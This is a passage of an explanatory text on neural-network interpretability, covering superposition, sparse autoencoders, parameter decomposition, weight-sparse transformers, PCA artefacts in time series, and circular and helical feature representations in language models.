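This filter subtracts the three pixels on the left of a 3 × 3 patch from the three on the right. The result is large where the picture gets brighter from left to right and zero where the brightness is even, so the filter detects vertical edges.

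In the smile regression, the coefficient on pixel (40, 60) was unreadable because that pixel could show an eye, a cheek or wallpaper. A filter slides across the picture, so each of its weights applies to a position within the patch rather than a fixed place in the frame. The weight in the middle of the last column, for example, always multiplies the pixel just to the right of the patch's centre. These relative positions are enough to define a vertical edge, whether it is on an eyelid or on wallpaper.

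Trained networks often contain filters like this. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) reports that researchers widely agree that Gabor filters, striped patterns that respond to edges at a particular angle, often form in the first convolutional layer.

### Curve detectors rebuilt by hand

In later layers, weights multiply the outputs of other units instead of pixels. We can still read them if we know what those units detect. Suppose one layer has units for short lines at different angles. A unit in the next layer detects arches if it has large positive weights for rising lines on the left of its patch, horizontal lines at the top and falling lines on the right.

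Cammarata and co-authors studied ten units of roughly this kind in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They first worked out what the units respond to without using the weights, then examined the weights that produce those responses.

*Curve Circuits* (2021) describes a test of whether the researchers understood how a trained network detects curves. Without looking at the original network's weights, one researcher wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of a new one. The program covered hundreds of units in five layers, building up to curve detectors. The team then measured how both networks responded to artificial curves. Across a range of radii and orientations, the hand-built units responded approximately as the trained ones did, but the hand-built units were not robust to changes in colour and texture.

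This is strong evidence, because someone who misunderstood the weights probably couldn't build a working copy. Researchers have also tested such interpretations by removing units. When they removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified right-facing animals.

But curves are a favourable case. They are easy to draw, people already have a word for them, and the detectors are a small part of the network. Cammarata and co-authors themselves say that not every unit is meaningful.

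### Both ends of a weight

These studies suggest that to read a weight, we need to know what both of its ends stand for. The £2,000 in the house-price equation connects floor area to a price. A first-layer weight connects a pixel's position in a patch to an edge, and a weight in the arch detector connects a short line to an arch.

*Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares a network's weights to the instructions in a compiled program. An instruction such as "add register 4 to register 7" is clear, but we learn little from it until we know what the registers hold.

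Reading a weight requires knowing what is at both ends of it, but that may not be enough. In the brain recordings that Haufe and colleagues analysed, the channels were known, yet a large weight could still serve only to cancel noise.

The condition usually fails because many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. In one image network, for example, one unit responds to both poetry and dice. If that unit has a weight of 0.4 to another unit, we cannot tell whether the weight is there for the poetry, the dice or both.

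Such units are common, especially in language models. GPT-4 wrote short explanations for 307,000 neurons in the older language model GPT-2, but only 5,203 of the explanations (1.7%) accounted for more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity.

### Five features in two dimensions

A network might mix features in this way because it has more features to store than dimensions to store them in. Elhage, Hume and colleagues called this superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and showed that it occurs in small networks. The idea had precursors, including compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that reconstructs long lists of mostly zeros from fewer measurements than the lists have entries. But Elhage and colleagues knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration of feature superposition in a neural network.

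Their toy model receives a list of feature values x, compresses it into a shorter list h, and tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature is zero with a certain probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Column i of W is the direction in which the model stores feature i. Training minimises the squared error, where errors count more for features the researchers designated as important.

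If five features are rarely zero, a model with two dimensions stores the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and drops the other three, much as PCA would. If the features are usually zero, the model can store all five by spacing their directions evenly, like the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions are then 72° apart, so their dot product is cos 72° ≈ 0.31. Directions two steps apart have a dot product of cos 144° ≈ −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, then Wᵀh is

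1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

Features 2 and 5 appear to be slightly active although they are zero. This error is called interference. A bias of −0.31 cancels it, and ReLU removes the negative numbers. The output is 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the others, which is the right feature with too small a value. (The trained model's biases and the lengths of its directions may differ from these.)

With two active features, the result depends on which two they are.

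| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When features 1 and 3 are active together, the output contains feature 2 instead of either one, because the sum of their directions points exactly along feature 2's direction, which lies between them.

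This mistake is tolerable if it is rare. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active in only 2.3% of inputs. If each is active half the time, two or more are active in 81% of inputs, so dropping three features makes more sense.

Now look at the first hidden unit. Its weights from the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so it responds to all of them. There is nothing wrong with the network, and the features are as simple as we could wish, but nobody could name this unit. (Rotating the whole pentagon would also leave the output unchanged, which is another parameter symmetry.)

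PCA on the hidden numbers would not help, because if the five features vary equally, the two eigenvalues are tied.

### What has happened to the account since 2022

Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks might be noisy imitations of much larger networks in which every feature has its own unit, but also wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Later research has made the theory more precise but has not fully settled how much of it applies to real networks.

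*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys this research and describes a result that explains why the ReLU matters. Suppose we store two features in one number, h = f₁ − f₂. If at most one feature is active, ReLU(h) gives f₁ and ReLU(−h) gives f₂, so the error becomes negligible as the features get sparser and are rarely active together. A linear formula can explain at most half of each feature's variance, because half of the variance of h comes from the other feature.

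The width a network needs also depends on how it reads the features back. If a single linear map must recover every combination of active features, doubling the number that can be active at once roughly quadruples the width needed. With sparse optimisation, which searches for the smallest set of active features that fits h, the same change only about doubles the width. For certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute all the answers than a layer needs to store them.

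Researchers usually do not know a trained network's true features, so they cannot count them and compare the number with the width. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition either. As Shi and colleagues note, rotating perpendicular feature directions away from the axes may make every unit respond to several features, even when there are enough dimensions for all of them.

A network that multiplies two inputs shows another way this can happen. It can use the identity

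xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4

and approximate the squares with ReLU units. Some of these units respond when either x or y is large. They look polysemantic, but there are only two inputs and plenty of room for both.

A unit may also represent a single thing that its examiner doesn't know about. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics might see a unit that tracks entropy respond both to heat and to the mixing of cold gases, and would probably call it polysemantic. The simplest version of the theory also assumes that every feature is a straight direction, which would leave out features that lie on a circle.

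### Sparse autoencoders

If features are sparse and stored as overlapping directions, we can try to recover the directions from a network's activations, the numbers its units produce. A sparse autoencoder does this for one layer. Given a list of activations a, it computes a much longer list of coefficients z and uses them to rebuild a:

z = ReLU(Ea + c)

â = b + z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ

In a common version, training minimises

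|a − â|² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ)

The penalty λ pushes most coefficients to zero. The second equation looks like the reconstruction of a face from eigenfaces, but the directions dᵢ can outnumber the dimensions and need not be perpendicular, and each input uses only a few of them. For the pentagon, a successful autoencoder would recover all five directions.

To interpret direction dᵢ, a researcher looks at the inputs for which zᵢ is large. If they all mention dogs, for example, the researcher might call the direction "dog". The researcher can then add or subtract the direction inside the network to see whether the output changes as expected.

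The reconstruction loses a lot of information in large models. When researchers replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million directions, the model performed only as well as it had after 10% of its training compute (reported in Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*).

Another problem is that the features depend on how many the autoencoder can use. With room for more, it may replace "dog" with "dog indoors" and "dog outdoors", which lets it reconstruct the activations more accurately with the same number of active features. This is called feature splitting. In the extreme case, every training example could get its own feature.

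Bushnaq and colleagues measured splitting in transcoders, which are like sparse autoencoders except that they predict a layer's output from its input. They compared a transcoder with 4,000 features to one with 32,000, counting two features as a match if the cosine of the angle between their output directions was above 0.5. They found that 57% of the features in the smaller transcoder had more than one match in the larger one.

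*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) concludes that activation-based methods, though powerful, do not yet provide a canonical way to divide a model into a small set of reusable mechanisms. Shi and colleagues also list the lack of a canonical set among the known failures of recovery methods, along with instability between random seeds. "Dog" and "dog indoors" may both accurately describe when a feature is active, in which case a network has no single correct number of features.

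Good scores do not guarantee that training found anything. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. A convincing list of example sentences is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a feature. Changing the feature and measuring the effect on the output is more informative.

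### Decomposing the weights themselves

Features describe what a network has computed, but not how its weights computed it. Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves into simpler parts. The simplest part is a matrix uvᵀ, where u and v are lists of numbers. Given an input x, it computes u(vᵀx), so it measures how much of the direction v is in the input and outputs that multiple of u. If we can say what v and u stand for, we can say what this part detects and what it produces, even if we can't interpret any entry in the original matrix.

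The difficulty is that a matrix can be divided in many ways. For example,

[3, 1; 1, 3] = [2, 2; 2, 2] + [1, −1; −1, 1]

[3, 1; 1, 3] = [3, 0; 1, 0] + [0, 1; 0, 3]

All four matrices on the right have the form uvᵀ. If the layer receives only multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1), the first division is better, because for each input one of its two blocks gives zero and we can ignore it. If the layer receives only multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the second division is better for the same reason. So the best division depends on the inputs as well as the weights.

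Attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025) splits all of a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, and trains them so that only a few matter for each input. Each component is as large as the whole model, so the method takes a lot of computation. Stochastic parameter decomposition (2025) uses small blocks like those above and trains an auxiliary network to predict which ones matter for each input. It tests these predictions by partly or completely switching off random combinations of the blocks predicted not to matter and measuring whether the output changes.

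Without testing combinations, the method could produce one component for each training example that gives the right output for that example, plus a remainder that makes everything add up. Each example would then need only one component, but the result would be a lookup table that explains nothing. The test excludes this solution because switching on a few of the other components would ruin the output.

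Bushnaq and colleagues made the test stricter by searching for the most damaging combination instead of relying on random ones. They applied this version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, dividing 24 weight matrices into 38,912 blocks. Only about 10,000 blocks had any noticeable use, and the model needed an average of 205 blocks per token.

Many of the blocks have simple descriptions. In the second attention layer, one block in the key matrix responds to the word "it", and one in the query matrix responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs. Together they help the layer recognise phrases such as "it is". The strength of their interaction depends on the dot product of their output directions, so this interpretation is not based on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

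Most query and key blocks were spread over several attention heads. One query-key pair makes tokens draw on the tokens just before them. Removing this pair's query block greatly reduced that behaviour, while removing other query blocks had little effect. Studying each head separately would have shown this one mechanism as several pieces.

The researchers also used the decomposition to edit the model. They chose a block that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, and changed its output direction so that the model would predict the letter "o" next, completing a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples balanced the intended change against side effects better. The researchers say they picked this behaviour because only a few blocks seemed responsible for it.

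Their results for the whole model are more mixed. With all the blocks switched on, it performed as well as the original had after 82% of its training compute. With only the blocks that the auxiliary network considered necessary, it matched the original at 12%. A 20-step search for damaging combinations of the supposedly unneeded blocks found ones that changed the model's predictions moderately, with a KL divergence of 0.83, where zero means no change. After 160 steps, the divergence was 25. Some sets of these blocks therefore matter a great deal, at least in combinations that the researchers would rarely try in practice.

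*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the work by recovering only the blocks that process a chosen set of inputs. This may be more practical for someone who wants to understand one behaviour, but it no longer aims for a complete list of the network's parts.

### Training with most weights at zero

Another approach is to train a network that is readable from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

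Each unit then has few connections, which makes it harder to spread one concept over many units. To test whether this helped, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of units that could do the task while every other unit stayed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

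The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One unit is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where that value determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

The model's circuit for nested lists represents a list's depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from the weights that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake when tested, as did dense models of similar ability.

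Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models have a better trade-off, but the researchers have been unable to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They expect sparse models will probably never match the most capable models.

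Even the sparse models are not completely readable. Some concepts remain spread over several units that also do other things, especially in harder tasks. For detailed study, the researchers chose three circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day of work.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many individual weights can be explained without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short Python rule for where the weight matters. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the rule is that the weight matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

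To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applies, which had to undo at least 75% of the damage. Restoring the weight everywhere else could undo at most 25%, and the rule could apply to no more than half of the text. The numbers below are the percentages of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
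| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| SimpleStories, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| SimpleStories, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The drop for the dense models shows that a rule can easily fit one piece of text by chance. The two SimpleStories models have the same architecture and training text, so the difference between 9.6% and 1.5% is good evidence that sparsity makes individual weights easier to explain. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights failed the strict test. Some may have a role that a short rule about nearby words cannot express, such as recognising that a phrase refers to a person.

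A rule that passes only describes when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also found that the percentages could change by up to 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

### Are the parts in the network or in the method?

Parameters may be meaningful once we divide them properly. On this reading, trained weights look like noise because we look at them one entry at a time, just as a rotated pentagon looks like noise when we look at one axis at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues add that their blocks, unlike a transcoder's features, always give a valid set of weights for the original architecture. They think the form of the answer therefore comes from the network.

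Their test of splitting supports them. Their method used 6,500 to 7,000 blocks every time, even though they gave it between half and four times the usual number. Only 2.7% of the blocks in the smallest version had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57% for the transcoders.

On the other reading, the parts mostly reflect what each method optimises for. Penalising active features produces sparse features, and searching for small blocks produces small blocks. Bushnaq and colleagues found direct evidence of this in transcoders. Transcoders trained to work together in one setting did 3 to 20 times worse in another, because they had learned to correct one another's errors instead of reproducing the original layers.

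The objection also applies to their own method. They ran it with different random seeds and compared each block with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine between output directions was about 0.48. Identical results would give 1, and untrained blocks gave 0.13. Transcoders trained in the usual way, layer by layer, scored 0.81, so a method's results can be fairly repeatable at a given number of features and still change when that number changes. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct decomposition and suggest that there may be a space of equally good ones.

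With sparse training, researchers don't have to choose a decomposition, because they can read the weights as they are. But a network trained to be simple may work differently from one trained without that constraint. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's unit for quotation marks and translated the change for the dense model, it became much more likely to produce a single mark where a double one belonged. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect, and the researchers call these results preliminary. J. Drori, whose sparse and dense SimpleStories models appear in the table, has warned that sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful, meaning they may not show how the full model works.

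The successful predictions and edits are hard to explain if the parts are only artefacts. A researcher who had imagined that the network averages brackets would have been lucky to predict that long lists cause errors. But an edit can work even if the same weights could be divided differently, as the two divisions of [3, 1; 1, 3] show. The evidence therefore supports the claim that some recovered parts have the effects people attribute to them much better than it supports the claim that a network has one true set of parts.

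### Networks for time series

None of these researchers took apart a network trained on time series, so we cannot tell from the figures for text and code how many units in, say, a heart-monitoring network are polysemantic. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that their method could be applied next to vision models and models of biological data.

The argument about first-layer filters should carry over to time series, because a convolutional network slides its filters along the recording. A filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1 on hourly electricity demand measures how much demand rises over two hours, whatever the time of day. Later layers would need the same work as in InceptionV1, and their units may be harder to name, because most people can recognise a curve but it takes a cardiologist to recognise many of the shapes in a heart recording.

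## Curves in plots of time series and language models: artefact or real feature

PCA on a collection of time series often produces wave-shaped components, and a plot of one component's weights against another's often shows a smooth curve. Both can happen when the series contain no rhythm. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss a demonstration by Shinn, who applied PCA to smooth signals and to signals shifted in time and got oscillating components, which Shinn called phantom oscillations.

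### A daily peak that comes early or late

Suppose electricity demand has one peak every evening, a Gaussian bump with a standard deviation of two hours. The peak has the same height each day, but its time varies with a standard deviation of half an hour. If z(t) is a peak at the usual time, then demand on a day when the peak comes late by τ is approximately

z(t − τ) ≈ z(t) − τz′(t) + ½τ²z″(t)

where z′ is the slope of the bump and z″ is the rate at which the slope changes. PCA subtracts the average day, which is about z + ½σ²z″, where σ is the standard deviation of the shifts. This leaves

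−τz′(t) + ½(τ² − σ²)z″(t)

The first component therefore has the shape of z′, which is positive before the usual peak and negative after it, and accounts for about 96% of the variance. The second has the shape of z″, a dip between two humps, and accounts for about 4%. An analyst might report a slow oscillation and a faster one, although demand rises and falls only once a day.

The first weight is proportional to τ and the second to τ² − σ², so if we plot one against the other, the days lie along a parabola, even though only the time of the peak varies. The first weight is still useful because it measures how early or late the peak was, but demand itself does not follow the component's wave.

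*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* uses the same expansion to explain a result from brain recordings. If every neuron in a group responds with the same bump, differing only in strength, one component describes them all. But if the neurons are recorded in different sessions, the animal may respond slightly earlier in some sessions than in others, and these shifts add components shaped like the bump's derivatives. In recordings from a memory task, the second and third components related to the animal's decision closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one. The researchers concluded that these two components were probably artefacts.

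Slowly changing series can produce phantom waves even without a shared peak. The covariance between two moments in such series depends mostly on the time between them, so the components are close to sine and cosine waves, as they are for a pattern shifted around a ring. Slow waves come first because smooth series contain little fast variation.

### Random walks

A random walk is an extreme case, because every step is independent of the others and the path has no pattern to find. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to one. They proved that for a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps, component k accounts for a fraction

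6 / (π²k²)

of the variance. That is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. After t of n steps, the walk's position along component k is proportional to

cos(πkt/n)

With θ = πt/n, the first two positions are proportional to cos θ and cos 2θ. Since cos 2θ = 2cos² θ − 1, a plot of the second against the first is again a parabola. Other pairs of components give other smooth curves, called Lissajous curves. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these predictions closely.

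In a random walk with many dimensions, each step is almost perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so the squared distance between two points is proportional to the number of steps between them. The squared distance between photographs of a sliding black square grows in the same way, as long as the square's first and last positions overlap. PCA plots depend only on the distances between points, so the photographs would trace the same curves as a random walk.

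People use PCA to picture how a neural network trains by recording all the weights after each step, running PCA on the record and plotting the path. The first two components of a random walk already account for 76% of the variance, so finding most of the variance in the first two components, as earlier researchers did, does not by itself show that training follows a simple route.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared the random walk with the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters. In the middle of training, the path of the weights strongly resembled the random walk's curves, so its smooth curves were not evidence of a simple route. But the first component had a larger share of the variance than it would in a random walk, especially near the end of training, which suggests that the weights were also drifting steadily in one direction.

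Maps of genetic data have the same problem. In a row of villages along a road, people might mostly marry someone from their own village or the next one. If each village differs from the one before it by small independent changes in thousands of gene frequencies, the row of villages is a random walk. The first component will then change steadily from one end of the road to the other, and the second will separate both ends from the middle. This can happen when nobody has moved further than the next village, but a historian who saw a map of the first component might conclude that a people had migrated along the road.

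Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, say that such local similarity is known to produce periodic shapes in component maps and to confound the signs of particular migrations. To correct for it, they proposed models that combine PCA with kriging, which estimates values on a map from nearby measurements.

### Checking for phantom waves

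We can often detect a phantom wave by checking the original series. In the electricity example, no single day has the dip that follows the hump in the first component. If we move every day's peak to the same hour and run PCA again, the components disappear, because all the variance came from the timing. Alignment works only if the series have a recognisable event to align. For a random walk, we can instead simulate data that are equally smooth but have no other structure, and look for differences from the real data, as Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein did.

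The order of the waves also helps to distinguish artefacts from real features. According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), phantom oscillations typically have a different frequency in each component, and the lower frequencies explain more of the variance. The paper examines a network that was trained to predict properties of atomic nuclei and represents each number of protons by a list of numbers. The first two components of these lists separated even numbers of protons from odd ones. Smoothness cannot easily explain this, because it favours slow changes and an even-odd pattern changes at every step.

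These checks can rule out some explanations, but a component that passes them could still be misleading. Dyer and Kording show three data sets with identical principal components: a single oval cloud, several overlapping clouds, and a set of points that trace the outline of a dinosaur. More elaborate methods can also go wrong. Dyer and Kording cite evidence that jPCA, a method for detecting rotations in brain activity, finds rotations in data that have none.

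Language models allow a stronger test, because researchers can change the numbers inside them and see what happens to the output.

### A circle of weekdays

Many researchers have worked on the assumption that language models store features as straight directions. We can treat a token's activations at one layer as a point x in a space of many dimensions. Under the linear representation hypothesis, this point is a sum

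x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

where vᵢ is the fixed direction for feature i, fᵢ is a single number that says how strongly the feature is present, and most of the fᵢ are zero. If there were a direction for French, for example, we could make the model's text more French by adding a multiple of it to x. Researchers call this steering.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, accept that activations are sums of features but question whether one number is enough for every feature. Some features with two numbers are two separate features. If latitude and longitude vary independently, for example, we can give each its own direction. A feature for dog breeds also splits, because a dog has only one breed and the features for different breeds are never active together. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation can split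 it in either of these ways. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, and both are needed to specify a position.

They searched for such features in GPT-2 and a larger model, Mistral 7B, by grouping similar sparse autoencoder directions. In GPT-2 they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. All three groups ranked in the top 28 of 1,000 by how hard they were to split.

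PCA could produce such a circle by itself. If the similarity between two days depends only on how many days apart they are, the components are again waves, and plotting the two waves with one cycle per week against each other puts the days on a circle in calendar order. A model might learn these similarities because people write about neighbouring days in similar ways, and might never use the circle to compute anything.

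GPT-2 may be an example. Engels and colleagues asked three models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" GPT-2 has circles for both weekdays and months, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly. Mistral 7B answered 31 weekday questions and 125 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143.

To find out whether the two better models used their circles, the researchers changed the day inside the model. They took the first five principal components of the activations for the day's token and fitted a linear map from these to a circle, on which day number α is at the point

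(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

In a question about Monday, they could then move the activation to the point for another day, such as Thursday. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions, so that the model could not get the original day from there. In early layers, this had almost the same effect on the answer as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about Thursday.

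They repeated the test with the circle from the sparse autoencoder in layer 8 of Mistral. The change made the answer for the new day about seven times as likely as the original answer, compared with about 13 times for the circle fitted directly to the questions. The sparse autoencoder had not been trained on these questions, so the circle is unlikely to be only a product of how the researchers chose their prompts.

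### Counting characters to the end of a line

A language model that continues text with a fixed line width has to predict where each line ends. It receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out how many characters are already on the line, compare that number with the width, and judge whether the next word will fit.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks its position in a line of text. For each character count from 1 to 150, they averaged the model's activations over many tokens at that position. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six principal components accounted for 95% of the variance among them. In the first three components, the curve looked like a helix.

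The curve also had ripples. Activations for nearby counts were similar, those for counts further apart pointed in partly opposite directions, and those for counts even further apart were somewhat similar again. Gurnee and colleagues produced the same ripples without a language model by taking points on a circle, each similar only to its neighbours, and using PCA to project them into five dimensions. The ripples also appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the rest.

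So the ripples follow from fitting many distinct positions into few dimensions. If the model itself has to do this, they are not an artefact of the researchers' analysis. To test whether the model used the curve, Gurnee and colleagues first set the activations in the curve's subspace to zero. The model's predictions got much worse when the next token was a line break, and changed little otherwise.

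The researchers then changed the model's character count in a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and whose next word, "aluminum", would not fit. In three neighbouring early layers, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count. Making this change only in the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether the model predicted a line break.

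A curve is useful here because of how attention compares two numbers. If the model stored the character count i and the line width k as single numbers, their dot product would be a multiple of i × k, which keeps growing as the line gets longer and has no peak near the end. Suppose instead that it stores them as angles θᵢ and θₖ on a circle. An attention head can rotate one by a small angle ε before taking the dot product, which gives

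cos(θᵢ + ε − θₖ)

This is largest when the count is slightly below the width, at any width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do something similar with the real curve. Several heads use different offsets, because one head alone would respond almost the same way to 5 remaining characters as to 17.

A model may be able to count without relying only on the helix. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that removing a similar helix from layer 5 of a model had little effect at normal line widths but increased the error for wider lines. The paper's fine-tuning experiments also show that a model can get better at the task without its internal counts becoming much more helical. Training the model directly on line breaks gave an average error of 4.6 characters, but the R² of the fit to a helix, over counts from 20 to 300, rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Training the counts to lie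 on an ideal helix gave an error of 7.3 characters, compared with 8.4 for an evenly spaced straight line.

### Blending activations

Blending two portraits gives a face with four eyes because the straight line between them leaves the set of realistic faces. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with a language model. They moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B from one day, month, letter or age to another, either in a straight line or along a curve.

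To get the curve for weekdays, they averaged the activations in layer 28 over questions with the same answer and drew a smooth loop through the seven averages. They then took 50 steps along each path, and after each step ran the rest of the model and recorded the probability it gave each day.

Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday, then to Thursday. Along straight lines, the probability tended to jump between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle an unrelated word sometimes became more likely than any single day. A straight line is therefore a poor way to steer the model gradually from one day to another.

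To measure how unnatural an output was, the researchers compared its probabilities pᵢ with the probabilities qᵢ of the nearest natural output, using

−log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The distance between two outputs is zero if they are identical. If a natural output gives Tuesday 80% and Friday nothing, for example, an output split evenly between Tuesday and Friday is at a distance of 0.46 from it. The first two columns of numbers below show these distances, averaged along the path.

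The researchers also ran the test in reverse, starting with a sequence of natural outputs and searching for activations that would produce them. The last two columns give R² for how closely those activations and the straight line followed the original curve.

| Concept | Distance, curve | Distance, straight line | R², activations found from outputs | R², straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
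| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The straight path was about 2.8 times as far from natural outputs as the curve. The reverse test is useful because it finds the path from the outputs without assuming the curve. It worked less well for ages than for the other concepts.

Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a small model to predict the next frame of a video in which a car drives out of a valley. When they moved the activations in a straight line between two positions of the car, the resulting pictures showed a car that was blurred or had no clear position, and then jumped to its destination. When they moved the activations along the curve, the car drove up the hill. The straight-line pictures are the closest equivalent to the double-lipped mouth, because we can see the result of the blend.

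*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar failure with numbers. The model's predictions formed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100, and the researchers tried to move its centre from 300 towards 700. Steering in a straight line made the predictions much too spread out by the time their centre reached 500. Steering along the curve moved the centre and kept the spread close to 100.

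These results show that straight lines can leave the region of natural activations. We learn less from them about the stretches of a curve between known points. The researchers drew the weekday curve through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so it is not surprising that the model answers "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" there, but those answers don't show whether anything lies between the two points.

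### Seven days or a ring?

Engels and colleagues thought the weekday circle might represent time continuously. In Mistral, the phrase "very early on Tuesday" moved the activation slightly towards Monday, and "very late on Tuesday" moved it towards Wednesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this interpretation and concluded that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle.

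They began with the same model as Wurgaft and colleagues, but moved the activation in layer 2 instead of layer 28. The output hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between, like a series of steps. The change was smoother when they moved the activation in layer 28, close to the output. The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues reported may therefore come partly from their choice of layer.

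Gupta and colleagues then looked for something that the points between two days could represent. Time of day moved the activations around the circle, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Weather phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

They also tested whether the model used these small shifts. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the activation for the day up to halfway towards the next or previous one. The predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). They then moved the activation by the same distance along a straight direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times. Moving it one way made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier, and moving it the other way made it 1.1 hours later. So the model represents the time of day, but not as a position between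 two weekdays.

Uncertainty about the day did not fill the gaps either. As a sentence went from "always on Monday, never on Tuesday" to an even split between the two days, the activations moved from the circle towards its centre but stayed near the line for one day or the other. In nearly 33,000 excerpts from web pages, the activations looked widely scattered at first. Most of this scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted that shift, seven clusters remained.

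This is good evidence against a continuous weekday ring, especially the experiment with the predicted hour. The steps in the output are weaker evidence, because part of the pattern came from the model's scores for the weekday names themselves. The researchers are also not certain that low sensitivity reliably marks natural activations. They point out that weekdays may be unusually likely to form separate clusters because they are a discrete concept. We cannot tell from these results whether colours or the positions of a car would also form separate clusters.

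The circle is still a useful description of how the seven days relate to one another, and moving an activation from one day to another still changes the model's answer. But a smooth loop through the seven average activations contains many points that the model may never use. Similarly, an analyst who photographed a head at only seven angles could draw a smooth curve through the pictures without learning whether the head ever stopped at any other angle.

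### Features that do follow straight lines

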